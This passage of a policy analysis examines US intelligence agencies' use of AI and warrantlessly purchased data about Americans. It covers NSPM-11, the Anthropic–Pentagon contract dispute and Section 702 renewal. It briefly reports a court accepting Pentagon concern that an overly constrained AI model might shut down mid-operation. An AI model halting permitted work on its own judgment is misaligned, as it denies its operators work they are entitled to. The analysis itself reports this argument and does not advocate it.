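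Yet Nguyen did not think the executive branch alone should decide what counts as unlawful domestic surveillance. Nguyen wanted Congress to write the ban into law, along with the testing and accountability requirements. This is a significant concession, because Nguyen ran such controls inside the NSA and supports the new approach. But copying the ban word for word would achieve little, because a statute against "unlawful" surveillance would not specify which surveillance is unlawful, and Congress would still have to say whether the protest search is allowed.

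The most critical response was EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), which dismissed the memorandum's commitment to civil liberties as lip service because the memorandum gives agencies little information on how to meet that commitment and has nothing like the 2024 framework. The text supports this criticism, although Trump did order a new governance policy. EPIC also objected that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", when the Constitution and privacy rules protect many noncitizens too. A memorandum cannot take away rights that come from the Constitution or a statute, and NSPM-11 also promises respect for constitutional protections without limiting them to citizens. Still, an official could read the reference to citizens as permission to worry less about permanent residents, whom Executive Order 12333 protects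 as US persons.

### The governance policy due in September 2026

The 90 days ended on September 3, 2026. As of early December, no governance policy appears to be public. Officials may have issued one without releasing it, since NSPM-11 does not require them to publish it. There also seems to be no public confirmation that they finished the classified annex.

Trump assigned the policy to OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security rules for those systems. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reported in mid-June that Trump had signed a policy to reestablish the committee.

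Under NSPM-11, the new policy should match the civilian AI rules "to the extent appropriate". Those rules include OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which replaced the Biden-era civilian rules and promises "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy". A policy that followed the OMB document closely could restore some of what Trump rescinded, but the words "to the extent appropriate" also allow departures from it.

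In the meantime, intelligence agencies' AI will not appear in the inventories that civilian rules require. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) tells agencies to omit any AI that is part of a national security system or used within the intelligence community. More guidance may follow from a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, October 5, 2026) says the task force will have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, which suggests a deadline around early February 2027.

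## Officials' arguments against a ban by Congress

Officials have defended their preference for internal rules in two public disputes. In 2024 the Biden administration opposed a House bill that would have stopped agencies from buying some kinds of data. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic wanted a contract term that barred the use of its model for mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon rejected it. Only the first dispute was about a statute, so some of the Pentagon's arguments apply less well to a ban by Congress.

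### The House bill of 2024

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act (H.R. 4639) would have barred intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The administration announced its opposition on April 16, 2024, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy*. The House passed the bill the next day, 219 to 199, with support from both parties. The Senate did not take it up, according to Just Security, and the bill died when that Congress ended.

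ODNI published the CAI framework the following month, so most House members probably voted without reading the internal rules that officials wanted instead of a ban.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's model Claude ran on the Pentagon's classified networks under a contract that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept the language, and the company refused. He formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on March 3, and the Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

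On surveillance, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed mainly about purchased data, if press accounts are right. The Decoder, relaying The New York Times, reported that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, pushed for permission to process commercial data, including location records and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the NSA use Claude on classified material gathered under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. In return, it wanted a binding guarantee that unclassified commercial data on Americans would be off-limits, which the Pentagon refused to give.

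Hegseth had blacklisted Anthropic under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one as unconstitutional retaliation. She wrote that invoking national security is "not a blank check" to punish critics (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

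On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Both cases concern the blacklisting, so neither is likely to settle whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyze data it has bought about Americans.

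### Adversaries and companies would keep buying

The Biden administration's main objection to H.R. 4639 was that it would bind only the US government. Brokers could still sell the same records to a Chinese front company or an insurer. The administration argued that Americans would then lose whatever protection their own agencies provide by using the data, without gaining any privacy.

Michael made a similar complaint about Anthropic in an interview with Pirate Wires (2026). He said AI companies buy databases and scrape the internet at enormous scale, "but I can't do that?"

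The administration overstated its case when it claimed that the bill would have no privacy benefit. A foreign government or an AI company can do serious harm with someone's location history, but it can't arrest them, deport them or put them on a US watchlist. The Fourth Amendment restricts the government but not private companies for much the same reason. The panel that advised ODNI had also treated state power as a separate danger from commercial snooping.

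Officials were already trying to stop adversaries from buying Americans' data. In the same statement, the administration cited President Biden's executive order meant to keep Americans' sensitive data away from "countries of concern". Eight days later, Biden signed a law that bars data brokers from selling such data to foreign adversaries or companies they control. Adversaries can still use middlemen or steal the data, so the concern remains, but it is a reason for Congress to regulate brokers as well as agencies.

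### Vital missions and unworkable exceptions

The administration also said purchased data was critical to "scores of vital missions", such as protecting American personnel, understanding China's government, tracking fentanyl shipments, detecting cyberattacks and disrupting terrorism.

In a more specific example, NSA director General Paul Nakasone wrote to Senator Wyden that the agency buys netflow data, which records which internet addresses exchange traffic and when. JURIST's *US senator releases letter alleging NSA buys personal data without warrant* (2024) reports that he called it "critical to protecting the US Defense Industrial Base". An NSA official said in a CNN story carried by KEYT that the agency uses technical filters to minimize the information it collects about Americans.

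The administration's statement omitted a good argument for an exception here. Foreign hackers often work through hijacked computers in the United States. An analyst who has no suspect yet may be unable to show a judge the probable cause that a warrant requires. A strict warrant rule could therefore block the search when it would be most useful.

The case against a ban is much weaker for other data. The administration called the bill's exceptions "narrow, unworkable" but did not explain which exception would fail or which mission the bill would stop. It also did not distinguish missions that need detailed records about Americans, such as a year of phone locations, from missions that usually don't, such as tracking drug shipments or the Chinese military.

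Agencies' disclosures about location data also suggest that they could operate under a restriction. Nakasone told Wyden that the NSA does not buy location data from phones or cars known to be in the United States. DIA does buy such data from phones. It had approved five requests to search the American part, which a judge could easily have handled, though the judge might have refused some of them. Congress could restrict location data and write a separate exception for cybersecurity.

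### Court rulings on compelled disclosure

Ronald Moultrie, the Pentagon's top intelligence official under Biden, made the legal argument in another letter to Wyden. He knew of no law or ruling, including *Carpenter*, that required a court order for data "equally available for purchase to foreign adversaries, U.S. companies, and private persons". A broker sells willingly, unlike the phone company in *Carpenter*, and it would be odd if only the military needed a judge's permission to buy what any company can buy.

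That was a defensible reading of the law when Moultrie wrote, and it still is, since *Chatrie* also involved data the government had compelled a company to provide. But it is a poor argument against a bill, because Congress would have much less reason to require a warrant for purchases if the courts already did. Congress can also protect more than the Constitution does. After Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, Congress reformed the program and then ended it, even though the third-party doctrine left such records unprotected by the Fourth Amendment.

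Moultrie's wording also leaves a gap, because data sold only to governments is not equally available to everyone.

Senator Ron Wyden also questioned whether the brokers had any right to sell the data. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced an order against a broker that had sold location data without people's informed consent. Wyden's office (2024), in *Wyden Releases Documents Confirming the NSA Buys Americans’ Internet Browsing Records*, argued that under the order people must agree to the sale of their data to "government contractors for national security purposes". Wyden knew of no company that warned people about such sales. He asked Haines to have agencies list the data they had bought and delete any that did not meet the FTC's standard.

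An FTC order formally binds only the company it names, so Wyden overstated the case when he called the agencies' purchases illegal. Still, an agency that claims authority to buy data because it is openly sold should care whether the seller obtained it lawfully. The CAI framework, released four months later, requires agencies to consider where a broker got sensitive data but does not forbid them to buy data collected without consent.

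### Existing bans on mass surveillance

Michael argued in February 2026 that Anthropic's surveillance clause was unnecessary because law and Pentagon policy already prohibit mass surveillance of Americans. "We have a robust set of laws about surveillance," he told DefenseScoop in *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’*, and he said the department would comply with them. He argued that a clause written by a supplier would add only the supplier's interpretation of those laws, which it might try to enforce during an operation. He also said "we're not the FBI" and that other departments handled domestic surveillance.

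Whether he was right depends on what counts as mass surveillance. Just Security reports that the Pentagon does not count its purchases of data as mass surveillance, however large they are. US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have also reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day.

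Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised this problem with Michael during the negotiations. In emails that a court released, he wrote that "all lawful uses" was too broad because US law permits domestic surveillance, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). He was more precise in a public statement quoted in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem*, saying that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

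Michael told CBS News in *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* that the Pentagon's final offer would acknowledge in writing the federal laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans. The offer would not have protected Americans' purchased data if those laws allow the purchase. Anthropic said the new language contained "legalese" that would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

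If the law already forbade what Anthropic feared, the Pentagon should have given up little by promising not to do it. Michael also objected to a private company setting any limits on the military, which gave him another reason to refuse. But he complained to Pirate Wires that he should be able to use purchased data too, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic's clause was redundant.

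The Army's surveillance of Americans during the Vietnam War also complicates his assurance about the military's role. The Army used some 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights groups, antiwar protesters and others, and it kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," Michael told CBS News. Most service members may well deserve that trust, but it does not replace a rule on whether they may search purchased data for protesters.

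Michael did not cite any of this as a reason to oppose legislation. He told DefenseScoop that new policies were for the president, Congress and the agencies to decide. Amodei likewise called AI surveillance "Congress's job", according to *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026). They disagreed about who should set limits until Congress acts. If mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, a statute that defined and banned it would restrict the Pentagon very little.

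### Whether internal rules keep pace

ODNI argued for a flexible CAI framework on the grounds that data and methods change too fast for fixed categories. The Biden administration also cited its own "comprehensive steps" on privacy when it opposed H.R. 4639. Congress is slow, and if it had listed sensitive types of data in 2024, it could easily have left out a harmless-looking record that a language model can now use to identify people. ODNI, by contrast, reissued its framework with stricter reporting rules within a year.

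Perhaps the best evidence for internal rules comes from a different program, Section 702 of FISA, which lets agencies compel US companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. Those communications include messages to and from Americans, which the FBI can search for without a warrant. Its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The FBI's internal approval rules probably explain some of the decline. But Congress wrote those rules into law in 2024, so the program also shows how an agency can try out a safeguard before Congress makes it binding.

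Internal rules have so far not kept up with AI. The framework for commercially available information (CAI) does not mention it. Trump withdrew the 2024 framework that did, and the executive branch can remove any such safeguard as quickly as it can add one.

Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that language models erode the older rules that protect Americans. Open-ended questions are one way this could happen. The FBI's approval rules apply when someone searches for an American's data. If an analyst asks a model who in a dataset is likely to join a protest, the analyst has not named anyone, and an agency could argue that the rules do not apply. A statute based on names and search terms would have the same weakness, so Congress would need to regulate what analysts learn about people as well as what they type.

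### The overseers since 2025

Internal rules also depend on people who can investigate violations and object to them. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is one of the few independent bodies with access to classified programs. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one member and no quorum. A federal judge ruled two of the removals unlawful that May, but the appeals court put the ruling on hold. It is unclear whether the board has a quorum now. Even with all five seats filled, it could not review every data purchase, because its authority covers only efforts against terrorism.

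In the same month Trump fired the Defense Department's inspector general, whose office can investigate whether military intelligence units follow their own rules.

ODNI's leadership has been unstable too. In June 2026 Trump named Bill Pulte, a housing finance official, as acting director of national intelligence, and by October Jay Clayton held the job. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, called Pulte "entirely unqualified" in an article on Techdirt, and noted that a 2004 law requires directors to have extensive national security expertise. EFF's objection is unsurprising, since it has wanted to reform Section 702 under every recent administration. Pulte's appointment also mattered for purchased data, because agencies report their sensitive purchases to a team that ODNI runs.

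Some internal oversight has survived. ODNI published its first report on purchased data in September 2026, and the FBI still counts its searches. Officials can fairly point out that Congress created the oversight board by statute, and the president emptied it anyway. A president could similarly undermine a ban on purchases if only executive officials could enforce it. The ban would be harder to undermine if courts could exclude the data as evidence or hear lawsuits from people whose data was bought.

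### Bills before Congress in late 2026

Congress has not passed a ban like H.R. 4639. The Government Surveillance Reform Act, a bipartisan bill with similar aims, was pending in July 2026. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the session ends in January.

Supporters of a ban have a better chance of attaching it to the renewal of Section 702, which Congress let lapse on June 12, 2026. Collection continues under a one-year certification that a court approved in March. In November the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would put lives at risk. Officials therefore do not object to every surveillance statute. Unlike a ban on purchases, which would take away a power, Section 702 gives them one they could not easily exercise without Congress.

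Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, wants to put the renewal of Section 702 in the annual defense bill before the new Congress arrives, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, and the program's supporters expect the next Congress to demand more privacy protections. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, who supports the program, predicted "a very different 702" if the vote slipped into 2027.

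On November 12, EFF and more than 25 other groups urged Congress to keep the renewal of Section 702 out of the defense bill. They want Congress to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages and to end warrantless purchases from data brokers. As of November 18, House and Senate negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include the renewal, and it was unclear whether the bill would restrict data purchases.

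If Congress does nothing, agencies can keep buying data, because the purchases need no renewal. Section 702 collection, however, can continue only until March 17, 2027, by the Brennan Center's calculation, unless officials get a new certification or Congress passes a new law.
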